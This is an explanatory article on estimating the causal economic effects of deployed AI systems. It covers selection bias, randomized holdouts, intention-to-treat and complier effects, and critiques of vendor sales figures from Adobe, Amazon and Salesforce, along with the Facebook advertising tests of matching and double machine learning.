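# Measuring the Causal Economic Impact of Deployed AI Systems

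## Effects, comparisons and selection

Measuring the causal economic impact of a deployed AI system means estimating how much of an outcome, such as a shop's sales, a worker's output or a country's growth, is due to the system. Firms, software vendors and governments publish many such figures, often based on comparing people who use AI with people who do not, or results before and after a launch. Neither comparison shows a firm what would have happened without the system it deployed.

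That missing scenario, what would have happened to the same people or firms without the AI system, is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it. *Answering Causal Questions Using Observational Data* (2021), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, describes the same difficulty for schooling. A person either finishes high school or does not, so only one of the two possible earnings histories occurs.

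The incremental effect is the outcome with the AI system minus the counterfactual outcome, and lift is the incremental effect as a percentage of the counterfactual outcome. A shop that sells 1,050 coats with an AI assistant and would have sold 1,000 without it has an incremental effect of 50 coats and a lift of 5%. The shop's records show the 1,050 sales, but the 1,000 has to be estimated, and nearly all the disagreement about AI's effects is about how to estimate it.

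### The gap between users and non-users

The obvious stand-in for the counterfactual is the people who did not use the system. To see what goes wrong, give every person two potential outcomes, Y₁ with the system and Y₀ without it. The records show Y₁ for users and Y₀ for non-users. Now add and subtract the one quantity that no record contains, the average Y₀ of the users, and the gap splits into two parts:

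gap between users and non-users = effect on the treated + selection bias

The gap on the left is the average Y₁ among users minus the average Y₀ among non-users, which anyone with a sales database can compute. The effect on the treated is the average of Y₁ − Y₀ among users. Selection bias is the average Y₀ among users minus the average Y₀ among non-users, which is the part of the gap that would exist even if AI had no effect. The identity is arithmetic, so it holds in any data set. A larger data set gives a more precise estimate of the gap, but we still can't tell how much of it is the effect on the treated and how much is selection bias.

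Suppose an online shop's AI assistant has no effect on sales. Some visitors are high-intent, meaning they have more or less decided to buy when they arrive, and 10% of them buy. Of the other visitors, 2% buy. High-intent visitors have more questions about sizes and delivery, so they use the assistant more, and they make up 52% of its users but only 20% of non-users. Out of 10,000 users, 5,200 high-intent visitors make 520 purchases and the other 4,800 make 96, for a conversion rate of 6.16%. Out of 10,000 non-users, 2,000 high-intent visitors make 200 purchases and the other 8,000 make 160, for a rate of 3.60%. The conversion rate is 71% higher among users than non-users entirely because of selection bias.

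If the assistant also raised each user's chance of buying by a tenth, users would convert at 6.78% and the gap would be 88%, even though the true lift was 10%. Comparing visitors with equal intent to buy would solve the problem, but shops do not record intent. Adobe's widely quoted conversion figures for shoppers who arrive from AI services compare groups that may differ in intent.

Workers also select themselves into using AI. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers and found that those who were more motivated or worked longer hours were more likely to have adopted generative AI. Working ten more hours a week was associated with an adoption rate 2.3 percentage points higher. These workers would probably produce more than their colleagues even without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which follows a software company's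 drive to double its developers' output, reports that productive developers accumulate AI use faster, so it treats the link between accumulated use and output only as an association.

Selection can also make the effect look smaller than it is. If a manager gives the assistant to the team that is furthest behind, the selection term is negative, and a useful tool may appear to have no benefit. A raw gap is therefore not a safe upper limit on the effect.

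### What randomization does

Random assignment removes the selection term by changing who ends up in each group. Suppose that half of the shop's visitors use the assistant, so that 36% of all visitors are high-intent. The shop now tosses a coin for each visitor instead of letting them choose. Because the toss is unrelated to intent, each group will on average be 36% high-intent and would convert at 4.88% without the assistant. The average Y₀ is therefore the same in both groups, the selection term is zero, and the remaining gap in conversion is the assistant's effect. The same is true for motivation, income and every trait that nobody thought to record. Economists call the randomly chosen group that does not get the system a holdout.

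Random assignment balances the groups only on average. With 1,000 visitors in each group, chance will typically make the share of high-intent visitors differ by about two percentage points, and with 100,000 in each, by about 0.2. Researchers express the remaining uncertainty as a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%.

### Offering AI and using it

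A firm can randomize who gets an AI tool but usually cannot make them use it, so one experiment can yield several effects.

The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference in outcomes between everyone offered the system and everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. Random assignment makes these two groups comparable on average. Excluding people who ignored the offer would undermine that comparison, because people who take up an offer differ from those who do not. This mistake is common even in medicine. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a review of 98 randomized trials from two leading medical journals in 2008, 49 of which added biased analyses that regrouped or excluded patients according to the treatment they had actually taken.

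In 1994 the economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist showed that an experiment of this kind can also measure the local average treatment effect, which is the average effect on people who use AI only because they were offered it. These people are called compliers. Always-takers use AI with or without the offer, like an employee with a private chatbot subscription, and never-takers don't use it in either case. The offer changes nothing for always-takers and never-takers, so the intention-to-treat effect equals the compliers' share of the population times the average effect on them. Their share is the difference in AI use between the offered group and the holdout, so dividing the intention-to-treat effect by that difference gives the local average treatment effect. If 60% of the offered group and 20% of the holdout use AI, and the offer raises average output by 2%, the local average treatment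 effect is 2% divided by 0.4, or 5%.

The division requires two assumptions that the coin toss does not guarantee. The first is that the offer does not put anyone off AI who would otherwise have used it. The second is that the offer is an instrumental variable, meaning that it shifts AI use and affects the outcome only through that use. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an experiment with customer-service agents at Alibaba, uses random access to an AI assistant as its instrument because the agents chose how much to use it. It also discusses the possibility that having the assistant on screen changes how agents work even when they ignore its suggestions, which would violate the second assumption.

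The result also becomes very unstable when the offer barely changes use, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) applies the same ratio to firms grouped by how much of their payroll went to work that generative AI can do, and reports it only where adoption clearly rises from group to group.

If nobody in the holdout can get the system, there are no always-takers, so compliers are the only users and the local average treatment effect equals the effect on the treated. Otherwise the two effects can differ, since always-takers may well be the people who gain most.

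The choice among these estimates can change the reported effect several-fold. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) gave randomly chosen patients access to a health chatbot, and 17.1% of them used it. Among patients who used it because they had access, the chance that a visit ended in any prescription fell by 27 percentage points, about five times the effect of access. Both estimates are correct, but a health system that applied the larger one to all its patients would greatly overstate the effect of offering the chatbot.

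The intention-to-treat effect is the natural guide to whether to offer a tool at all, because it already includes the people who will ignore the offer. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) makes this case for education, on the grounds that institutions can permit or forbid AI but cannot force students to use it. A firm deciding whether to renew its present users' licences needs the effect on the treated, since cancelling would take the tool from those people. A firm that pays per active user, or expects a different take-up elsewhere, needs the local average treatment effect, which measures the gain for each additional user. None of the three is much help in predicting the effect of a mandate, because a mandate works on never-takers, who did not use the system in the experiment.

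*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports a set of field experiments in online retail. In its trial of AI-written marketing messages, only about 40% of the treatment group received one during a cautious rollout. The study gives the intention-to-treat effect as a lower bound on the gain and a figure adjusted for exposure as an upper bound. The upper bound assumes that exposure within the treatment group was random, so that those who got no message would have responded to one like those who did.

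The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that the intention-to-treat effect is not always the cautious choice, although some researchers prefer it as such because non-use dilutes it. Dilution shrinks measured harms as well as benefits, so an unsafe treatment can look safe. When two treatments are compared, the one that people stick to can look more effective even if both work equally well. A firm that tests two AI assistants against each other could easily pick the one with the nicer interface and believe it had found the better model.

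### Outcomes and levels

Even a clean experiment measures only the outcome it records, but claims about AI often treat evidence about one outcome as evidence about another. The most common starting point is time saved, which does not translate hour for hour into extra output. Users in Suh and Oh's survey reported that AI had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, yet the correlation between a worker's time saved and the change in that worker's output was only 0.008. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as slack on the job. The true link may be stronger, because both quantities are workers' own estimates and random error in them pulls the correlation towards zero.

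More output may come with lower quality. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* counts pull requests, the batches of code changes that developers submit for approval, and acknowledges that these measure only activity. Its quality checks showed no sudden drop, but they cover a short period and would miss defects that surface later.

Revenue can also rise without profit rising. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, work through a typical retail campaign that costs 14 cents per customer. Customers spend $7 on average, and the campaign lifts that by 5%, or 35 cents. If the retailer keeps half of each extra dollar after paying for the goods, it earns 17.5 cents on the 14 it spent, a return of 25%. If it keeps 40%, it earns 14 cents and breaks even. The same calculation applies to an AI assistant with running costs, so a reported sales lift isn't enough to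 tell whether the assistant is profitable without the margin and the cost.

Studies differ in the level at which they measure effects (task, worker, firm or economy) as well as in the outcome. A gain at one level may shrink or vanish at the next. From task to worker, it shrinks mostly because the task is only part of the worker's week. Halving the time for a task that fills a tenth of the week frees 5% of the week.

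Time saved by individual workers does not necessarily increase a firm's output, because production has several steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a firm that must complete every step to produce anything, so the step with the least capacity limits output. Suppose a software feature takes four hours to write and six to specify, review and release. AI that halves the writing time cuts the total from ten hours to eight. If the firm can move people freely between steps, it can produce 25% more. If only the current reviewers can review, and they were already the bottleneck, output does not rise. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) adds that better AI on technically specified tasks may bring limited gains unless organizational tasks, such as coordinating people, improve as well.

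An economy's gain from AI can differ from the sum of its firms' gains. A sale made through one shop's AI assistant may be a sale lost by a rival, in which case the shop's incremental gain adds nothing to the country's total. Economists call the effect of one unit's treatment on other units' outcomes a spillover. The potential outcomes framework assumes there are no spillovers, so it leaves out changes in prices and wages when many firms adopt AI at once. Gains are also not shared evenly with the workers who produce them. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) cites a finding by Humlum and Vestergaard that only 3–7% of the time saved with chatbots passed into pay, though this finding predates firms' adoption of AI agents.

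Studies can also underestimate the effect of AI. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* tested each AI application separately and notes that this design misses any gains from using several together.

### The precedent of advertising

Advertising researchers faced selection long before AI firms did, because advertisers target people who are already likely to buy. Online advertising has a further problem, which Lewis and colleagues call activity bias. People who browse more on a given day see more ads, and they also do more of everything else online. In one campaign on Yahoo, searches for the advertised brand roughly doubled among viewers on the day they saw the ad. Searches rose almost as much in a randomized control group that saw an unrelated ad, and the brand's ad itself raised them by 5.1%.

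In an experiment with 1.6 million customers of a North American retailer, the researchers also set aside their control group and compared people who had seen the ads with people who had not, as an analyst without experimental data would. This estimate was three times the size of the experimental one and had the opposite sign, because heavy Yahoo users, who were more likely to see the ads, bought less at that retailer regardless of the ads. The experimental estimate, a sales increase of nearly 5%, was too noisy to rule out zero, but the naive estimate would have appeared highly significant.

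Advertising research is useful here because ad platforms can withhold ads at random from millions of people and compare the results with estimates from non-experimental methods. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) makes this comparison using 663 experiments at Facebook.

The comparison with advertising fits some AI claims better than others. In the retail campaign above, even a profitable ad explains only about 0.0005% of the variation in customer spending, so very slight selection creates a bias larger than the ad's effect. An AI tool that someone works with all day could change output far more, and the same amount of selection would then distort the estimate proportionally less. A shopping assistant is more like an ad because it is one of many influences on a purchase that the customer may have decided on before opening the chat.

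## How sales figures credited to AI mix selection with effect

Some of the most widely quoted figures on AI and online sales come from Adobe, Amazon and Salesforce. Adobe compares visits to shops, Amazon compares its own customers, and Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, compares orders and whole firms. The shoppers or firms chose whether to use AI, so each figure contains selection bias as well as any effect of AI.

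### Visits from AI services

On Cyber Monday 2026, visits to US retail sites from AI services ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits did, up from 17% a year earlier. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) presents both figures under the heading "AI usage is driving more revenue for U.S. retailers".

Adobe counts a visit as AI traffic if it starts with a click on a link in an AI chat service or browser. The comparison group is all other visits, including those from social media, email and paid search. Adobe reports the difference in conversion rates only as a ratio. It doesn't give the two rates or AI's share of visits, and it mentions no adjustment for what people had come to buy.

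People who click through from a chatbot are probably closer to buying than the average visitor. GeekRadar's *Visits from AI tools to US shops more than doubled* (2026) gives the example of someone who has already chosen a computer monitor and asks a chatbot only for a link to the shop. The shop records an AI visit, even though the chatbot played no part in the decision to buy. By contrast, someone who taps on a picture in a social media feed may not have planned to buy anything.

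Such clicks are also rare. In ten months of household browsing data, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) finds clicks to outside websites in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. About three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded click-through. People who do click are unlikely to be typical of everyone who shops with a chatbot.

The stage of the shopping journey affects the conversion rate separately from intent, because the rate is calculated per visit, not per person. A shopper who visits a shop four times to compare tents and buys one on the fifth visit has a conversion rate of 20%. If the same shopper compares the tents in a chatbot and visits the shop once to buy one, the rate is 100%, even though the shop still sells one tent.

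A change in who uses AI can therefore move Adobe's figure even if the effect of AI stays the same. In the earlier example of an assistant with no effect, the gap was 71% because 52% of users were high-intent. If only about 28% had been high-intent, the gap would have been 17%. Such a shift is quite possible, since AI traffic grew by 91% between the two Cyber Mondays, so nearly half of the 2026 visits were additional.

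Even a technical change can alter the mix of visits being measured. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) reports that the share of engaged visits among those from ChatGPT to a website rose from 49% in January to 90% in May. Most of the increase came when bot filtering changed in mid-March. Filtering out automated visits that never end in a purchase would raise a conversion rate in the same way.

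Adobe's figures have changed a lot over time. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) cites an Adobe report from March 2025 in which AI visits converted worse than others. TechCrunch's *Amazon's AI chatbot Rufus drove sales on Black Friday* gives Adobe's figure for Black Friday 2025, and GeekRadar gives Adobe's figures for September 2026.

| Period | Conversion rate of AI visits, relative to others | Revenue per AI visit, relative to others |
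|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | −9% | – |
| Black Friday 2025 | +38% | – |
| Cyber Monday 2025 | +17% | +35% |
| September 2026 | +90% | +83% |
| Cyber Monday 2026 | +72% | +103% |

Black Friday and Cyber Monday are three days apart, and AI services are very unlikely to have lost half their effect over a weekend. The mix of shoppers almost certainly changed, among AI visits, other visits or both. Revenue per visit is the conversion rate times the average order value, so the table also implies that the average order from AI visits was about 4% smaller than from other visits in September 2026 and about 18% larger on Cyber Monday. Either different people were using AI on Cyber Monday, or people were using it for different purchases.

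The gap also depends on which visitors are used for comparison. Kaiser and Schulze compared ChatGPT with eight other channels at 973 online shops, using data up to July 2025. For the same shop, device and month, visitors from organic search (the unpaid results) were 13% more likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT, visitors from affiliate links were 86% more likely, and visitors from social media ads were 53% less likely. A shop's AI visitors may therefore compare well with its other visitors if it buys a lot of social media advertising, but poorly if it has many affiliate partners.

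The results also depend on which shops are studied. In Kaiser and Schulze's data, visitors from organic search converted at a higher rate than those from ChatGPT, but an industry study of 100 websites that they cite found the reverse, with rates of 3.9% for organic search and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Kaiser and Schulze's data are more than a year old, ChatGPT's conversion rate was rising throughout the period they cover, and Kaiser works for the company that supplied them. Their study still shows that visits from AI don't consistently convert better than other visits.

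Kaiser and Schulze had to rely on attribution, which credits a sale to something the buyer interacted with beforehand, whether or not that interaction caused the sale. They used last-click attribution, which gives all the credit to the channel that brought the buyer to the shop for the purchase. If someone learns about a running watch from ChatGPT, then searches for it on Google and buys it, last-click attribution credits the sale to search.

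Shoppers usually seem to reach a recommended store without clicking the chatbot's link. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked people's chatbot conversations to their later browsing at twenty large retailers. Of the visits made within a day of a chatbot recommending the store or one of its products, 89% showed no sign of the chatbot's link, and 54% followed a web search. Adobe's method would put the visits with no sign of the link in the comparison group. If AI advice makes people more likely to buy, it therefore raises conversion in both groups, which makes the gap between them smaller.

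Iannelli and Ai also have some evidence that the advice changes behaviour. Among people who had not been to the store in the past week, visits to the named product rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers. Visits did not rise when the same people were equally active online but had received no such answer. This is evidence of an effect only if people had not chosen the product before they asked, and the data cover visits but not purchases. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject.

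### Amazon's assistant Rufus

Amazon can directly record how customers use its shopping assistant, Rufus, because it is built into the shop. In October 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers who use Rufus while shopping are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. He also expected Rufus to bring in more than $10 billion a year in "incremental" sales, as Smith (2025) reports in *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective*. By February 2026 the estimate was nearly $12 billion, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Amazon has since made Rufus part of a product called Alexa for Shopping, as the software vendor Nova notes.

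The 60% figure is a raw gap between users and non-users. The Keyword describes a pitch to advertisers in which Amazon nevertheless uses the figure, without making clear which interactions it covers.

Data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower suggest that people turn to Rufus when they are more set on buying. Rufus users accounted for 30% of Amazon app sessions at the start of November 2025 and 40% on Black Friday. Sensor Tower's *From Scroll to Sold*, based on 60,000 US shoppers, also attributes the holiday surge in Rufus use to stronger intent. But timing alone explains little of the gap in conversion rates. If both days had the same number of sessions and people were twice as likely to buy on Black Friday, with or without Rufus, Rufus sessions across the two days would convert only about 8% better than other sessions. Most of the selection would have to come from differences between shoppers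 on the same day.

Customers who use an AI tool can differ greatly from those who don't. In *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied 31 million customers of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, of whom 6.1% had tried its AI assistant. Adoption was 12.8% in the Black Diamond loyalty tier and 4.7% among Silver members. It was also higher among customers aged 50 and over (10.7%) than among those under 24 (4.6%), although general-purpose chatbots tend to attract younger users. Adopters searched more than twice as often as other customers and spent more than twice as long logged in. Yan and colleagues point out that heavy users also see the assistant's icon more often, so they may try it without being any keener on AI than other customers.

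Over about two months, adopters placed an average of 4.0 orders each and other customers 2.5. This 62% gap is close to Amazon's and amounts to 2.9 million orders across all adopters. Shopping journeys that included a recorded chat in that period produced only about 98,000 orders, so even if the assistant caused all of them, they would make up about 3% of the gap. Unless earlier chats had a large and lasting effect, nearly all the rest exists because customers who try the assistant tend to order more anyway.

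Amazon's $10 billion figure is different because "incremental" implies that the company has subtracted what customers would have bought anyway. It is unclear how Amazon does this. Smith reports that the estimate uses a seven-day rolling attribution model and a metric that Amazon calls "downstream impact".

An attribution window is the period after someone uses an AI system during which their purchases are credited to it. With a seven-day window, a tent bought on Saturday is credited to Rufus if the customer asked it about the tent on Monday. The window includes purchases by people who take a few days to decide, but also purchases that would have happened without Rufus. Someone who orders from Amazon every week will have an order in the window whenever they use Rufus, and if they use it every week, all their orders will fall inside a window. Lengthening the window can only add to the credited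 sales, even if Rufus has no effect.

Downstream impact may be a more careful measure than the word "attribution" suggests. *The challenges and realities of retailing in a COVID-19 world* (2021), a study of shopping in Austria that uses Amazon search data, defines it as an econometric estimate of how an action changes a customer's later purchases. The model makes a counterfactual comparison by predicting what the customer would buy, typically over the next 365 days, after taking the action today and after taking it later or never. That period is longer than the seven-day window, so Amazon may have adapted the metric for Rufus, or the two periods may apply to separate steps in one calculation.

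Amazon's researchers have published methods for this kind of estimate. *Double Machine Learning at Scale to Predict Causal Impact of Customer Actions* (More, Kotwal and colleagues, 2024) applies one to hundreds of actions and hundreds of millions of customers. *Valuing an Engagement Surface using a Large Scale Dynamic Causal Model* (2024) estimates the value of shop features that, among other things, answer customers' questions. The first method adjusts statistically for differences between customers, and the second is explicitly observational, so both depend on how well Amazon's data capture what a customer already intended to buy.

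A rough calculation suggests that Amazon attributes most of the 60% gap to selection in its own estimate. If 30% of sessions involved Rufus and Rufus caused the whole gap, it would cause 0.3 × 0.6 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 1.6), or 15%, of all purchases. Amazon's revenue outside cloud computing and advertising was about $130 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so Rufus would be adding about $20 billion every three months, or $80 billion a year. Sensor Tower's 30% comes from US app users in a busy month, while Amazon's revenue is worldwide and includes more than product sales. Yet even one-fourth of the result would be $20 billion a year, twice what Amazon claimed.

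This makes the $10 billion more believable than the 60%, but does not confirm it. Amazon may well have tested Rufus against a holdout and may know quite precisely how much of the $10 billion or $12 billion is incremental. But it did not present such a test with either figure, so outsiders cannot check.

### When AI gets the harder purchases

Selection can also hide a benefit. Suppose that, without an assistant, 2% of people considering a complicated purchase would buy, compared with 6% of people considering a simple one. The assistant raises both rates by a quarter, to 2.5% and 7.5%. If 80% of users are considering a complicated purchase, users convert at 3.5%. If only 20% of non-users are, non-users convert at 5.2%. The users' conversion rate is then 33% lower than the non-users', even though the assistant raised it by 25%.

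People seem to bring harder problems to AI. Ctrip's customers mostly used the assistant for questions that are difficult to turn into keywords, and 42% of their requests were about attractions. Journeys with a chat lasted 104 hours on average and included 53 hotel searches, compared with 34 hours and 9 searches for journeys without one. Customers who chatted may have been planning more complicated trips, which would bias a comparison against the assistant, or they may have been keener to travel, which would bias it in the assistant's favour.

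The gap can even reverse depending on which users an analyst picks. Ctrip journeys with a chat led to 61% more orders than journeys without one. But in the 42% of chat journeys that involved no hotel search, customers placed 29% fewer orders than in journeys without a chat. Many of these customers were asking about local transport or needed customer service. An assistant that handles complaints can have a low conversion rate even when it handles them well.

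Kaiser and Schulze found something similar across shops. ChatGPT's share of traffic was 4.6 times as large for sites in complex categories, such as vehicles and finance, as for sites in simple ones. In the raw data, visitors from ChatGPT converted at a much lower rate than those from other channels, but the difference narrowed substantially when visits were compared within the same shop, device and month. In complex categories, visitors from ChatGPT converted at a higher rate than those who came through organic search, through email or directly. Adobe's early figure of 9% lower conversion is therefore no evidence that AI discouraged people from buying.

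AI traffic may also look weaker than it is if it includes more new customers and they buy less readily than regulars. Iannelli and Ai found that 27% of people who had not visited a store in the past week arrived through the chatbot's link, compared with 12% of recent visitors.

### Sales "influenced" by AI

Salesforce credits AI with $67 billion of the $336.6 billion that shoppers worldwide spent online in Cyber Week 2025, the seven days up to Cyber Monday. It writes in *AI and Agents Propel Cyber Week to Record $336.6B in Global Spend* (2025) that AI and agents "drove" these sales and also that they "influenced" 20% of orders. "Drove" means that AI caused the sales, but a sale may count as "influenced" if the shopper merely had some contact with AI along the way.

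The contact can be a personalized product recommendation or a customer service conversation. Salesforce does not explain whether seeing a recommendation is enough, how soon the purchase must follow, or whether a conversation after the order counts. At Ctrip, customers mostly contacted support after ordering, and the agents in Salesforce's release also handle address changes and returns.

Salesforce credited AI with $60 billion of $314.9 billion in online sales in 2024, or 19%. For 2026 it forecast $75.8 billion of $357 billion, or 21%, according to TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026). The share barely moved over two years, even though AI traffic to retail sites doubled in the last year. Most of the credited sales therefore probably come from product recommendations, which shops used long before chatbots. TMTPost describes the $75.8 billion as influenced by AI, but The Agile Brand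 Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026) labels the same amount "AI-Driven Sales" in its headline.

Year-on-year growth doesn't settle whether AI created all $67 billion of the sales credited to it in 2025. Without that amount, sales would have been $269.6 billion, about 14% below the 2024 total, which would be an extraordinary slump in a week when actual sales grew by 7%. But the 2024 total includes $60 billion that Salesforce also credits to AI. Subtracting the credited sales from both years leaves growth of about 6%, which is ordinary.

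The arithmetic alone cannot refute the claim, but the claim holds only if, without recommendations and chatbots, shoppers would have spent a fifth less online and none of them would have found the same product through the search box or bought a different one. Some of the $67 billion may well be incremental, but Salesforce has published nothing that would show how much.

### Retailers that choose AI agents

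Salesforce also compares whole firms. In Cyber Week 2025, retailers that used its Agentforce software and had their own branded AI agents increased sales 32% faster than those without. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) gives the difference as 69% for 2026.

These are ratios of growth rates, so they make the differences in growth sound larger than they are. If the other retailers grew by 7%, growing 32% faster means growing by 9.2%, a difference of about two percentage points. These ratios also become erratic when growth is slow. In TMTPost's report of the November 2026 forecast, brands with shopping agents grow seven times as fast as those without. The 69% figure came only two weeks later. The two figures may cover different periods, but a constant gap of six percentage points could produce both. Growth of 7% is seven times growth of 1%, and growth of 14.7%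 is 69% faster than growth of 8.7%.

The firms chose for themselves whether to launch an AI agent. A retailer that launches one before its busiest week probably has money to invest, a capable technical team and a website in good order, all of which would help sales even without the agent. Fast growth may also be the reason a firm buys an agent, because it needs help answering many new customers. Some retailers may launch an agent together with a new website or a larger advertising budget, and the comparison would credit the agent with the effects of those changes too.

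Comparing growth rates removes lasting differences in size between retailers, but not differences in how fast they were already growing. A brand that was growing by 9% a year before it had an agent would still appear in Salesforce's comparison as a success for AI. The same retailers' earlier growth rates would reveal part of this problem, but Salesforce's 2025 release does not include them.

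## Whether statistical adjustment can remove selection

A company without a holdout usually deals with selection by comparing people who use AI with similar people who do not. For example, if most users of a shop's assistant are loyal customers, the analyst compares them with loyal customers who never opened it. This removes selection only if the company's records capture every difference between users and non-users that affects the outcome. Advertising researchers have checked how often this works by running both the adjusted comparison and a randomized experiment on the same campaign.

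### Comparing users with similar non-users

An analyst can pair people who are alike on two or three traits, but no two people are alike on thousands. Propensity-score matching therefore condenses the traits into one number, each person's estimated probability of using the system. In the version that Gordon and colleagues tested at Facebook, a model predicts this probability from the recorded traits, and the analyst sorts people into 100 groups, each one percentage point wide. Users and non-users in the same group had about the same probability of use, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the effect for that group. Averaging these differences, with more weight on groups that contain more users, gives an estimate of the effect on the treated.

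Double machine learning adds a second model. One model uses people's traits to predict how likely each person is to use the AI system, and the other uses them to predict the outcome, such as a purchase. The analyst subtracts both predictions from the actual values. Someone with a 30% predicted chance of using the system has a remainder of 0.7 if they used it and −0.3 if they did not. The estimated effect is the slope of the purchase remainders against the use remainders, which is positive if people who used the system more than predicted also tended to buy more than predicted. Having two models makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in either. To keep the models from fitting noise, the analyst trains them on one part of the data, calculates the remainders on another, and then rotates the parts.

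Both methods assume unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same recorded traits, no unmeasured factor affects both use of the system and the outcome. Analysts cannot confirm this from the data, because the data do not record those factors. Both methods also need overlap, meaning that every kind of person has some chance of using the system and some chance of not using it. If every loyal customer uses the assistant, the analyst has no loyal non-users for comparison.

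Adjustment can leave much of the selection bias in place when the records are good but incomplete, as the earlier example of a shop assistant with no effect shows. Users converted 71% more often than non-users because more of them were high-intent. If the shop recorded intent, both methods would find the true lift of zero. If the shop instead records only whether visitors have looked at the product before, some of the bias remains. Suppose 80% of high-intent visitors and 20% of the others have looked before. Among visitors who have, 8.5% of users and 6.0% of non-users buy. Among the rest, 3.7% of users and 2.5% of non-users buy. After matching on this record, the assistant still appears to raise sales by 44%. More visitors would make this estimate more precise but would not reduce its bias.

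### The test at Facebook

Each of the 663 ad experiments that Gordon and colleagues studied had a random holdout, so the researchers knew the true lift to within sampling error. They set the holdout aside and kept only the people whom the campaign could have reached. In the median experiment, 77% of these people saw the ad. The researchers tried to estimate the same lift by comparing people who saw the ad with those who did not, as an advertiser might after a campaign with no holdout.

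The data were far better than what most advertisers have. They contained more than 5,000 features, including age, number of friends, interests, recent ad clicks and up to a month of earlier dealings with the advertiser. They also included Facebook's estimate of how likely each person was to act on the ad, which helps determine who sees it. The median experiment covered 7.4 million people. Both methods used deep learning models to make their predictions.

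The experiments tracked outcomes at different stages of a purchase, from viewing a page to putting something in the basket to buying it. The version published in *Marketing Science* in 2023 gives these median lifts, as Gordon and colleagues summarize them:

| Purchase stage | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle | 18% | 58% | 176% |
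| Late | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The median estimate from double machine learning was about three times too high for the early and middle stages and nearly five times too high for the late stage. Matching was off by a factor of six to thirteen.

The medians understate the errors for individual campaigns, because some estimates were much too high and others much too low. Half of the double machine learning estimates missed the experimental lift by more than 115 percentage points at the early stage, 103 at the middle stage and 57 at the late stage. An advertiser therefore can't correct the estimates by dividing them all by three. In one group of campaigns, the experiments found a late-stage lift of about 4%, while the middle half of the double machine learning estimates ran from −62% to +41%.

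Both adjustment methods still came closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison did for roughly four-fifths of the outcomes. Double machine learning removed at least half of the raw comparison's error for between 52% and 66% of outcomes, depending on the stage. For nearly a fifth of outcomes, however, it made the error larger, and an advertiser without an experiment could not tell whether it had helped or hurt.

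### What the records leave out

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook chooses an ad by auction each time it has a slot to fill. A person sees a particular ad only if it enters the auction, wins and lands on a part of the page that the person scrolls to. This depends on circumstances at that moment, such as which other advertisers are bidding and whether the campaign has used up its daily budget. But most of the 5,000 features date from the Sunday before the campaign began. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points, and storing them all for later measurement would be very expensive.

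This diagnosis is plausible but remains a conjecture, because the researchers could not add the missing data and rerun the test. They cite one encouraging case, in which another researcher, Tunuguntla, built an ad-buying system that recorded every bid, then used those records to recover the effect an experiment had found.

Activity bias, described earlier, is one form of selection that such records can easily miss, because age, interests and last month's browsing are poor guides to whether someone is having an active day online. In a test from their 2011 paper on the subject, Lewis and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to watch a video promoting Yahoo. These people were much more likely to visit Yahoo on the day they watched it than on earlier days, but visits rose about as much among people who had watched an unrelated political ad. Both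 groups were having an active day online, and the video's effect was small and statistically insignificant. The researchers found the same pattern in sign-ups at an online broker.

Comparing people with their own past does not remove selection that changes from day to day, because a person's active days differ from their ordinary ones. It works better when selection is stable. In the Yahoo retail campaign where the naive estimate had the wrong sign, heavy Yahoo users were already buying less before the ads appeared. Difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one, removed this lasting gap and gave an estimate only slightly higher than the experimental one.

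Selection on momentary intent is harder to remove. Search ads appear when people have just typed what they want, and someone who searches for "ebay shoes" will very probably buy shoes on eBay with or without an ad. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, measured the effect of such ads in field experiments at eBay. A regression of sales on ad spending, with controls for region and date, gave an estimated return of more than 1,600%. The experimental estimate was −63%, a loss of 63 cents per dollar spent. Ads that appeared when people searched for eBay by name had no measurable short-term benefit. According to Lewis and colleagues, eBay had been wasting tens of millions of dollars a year.

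At Facebook, adjustment worked better when there was less selection to remove. Errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They were also smaller when few people would have acted without the ad, in which case exposed and unexposed people can't differ much in how often they would have acted anyway. A larger share of unexposed people helped too, probably because it gave the models more candidates for comparison. But Gordon and colleagues found that the average error remained high even in these settings.

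### Predicting effects from past experiments

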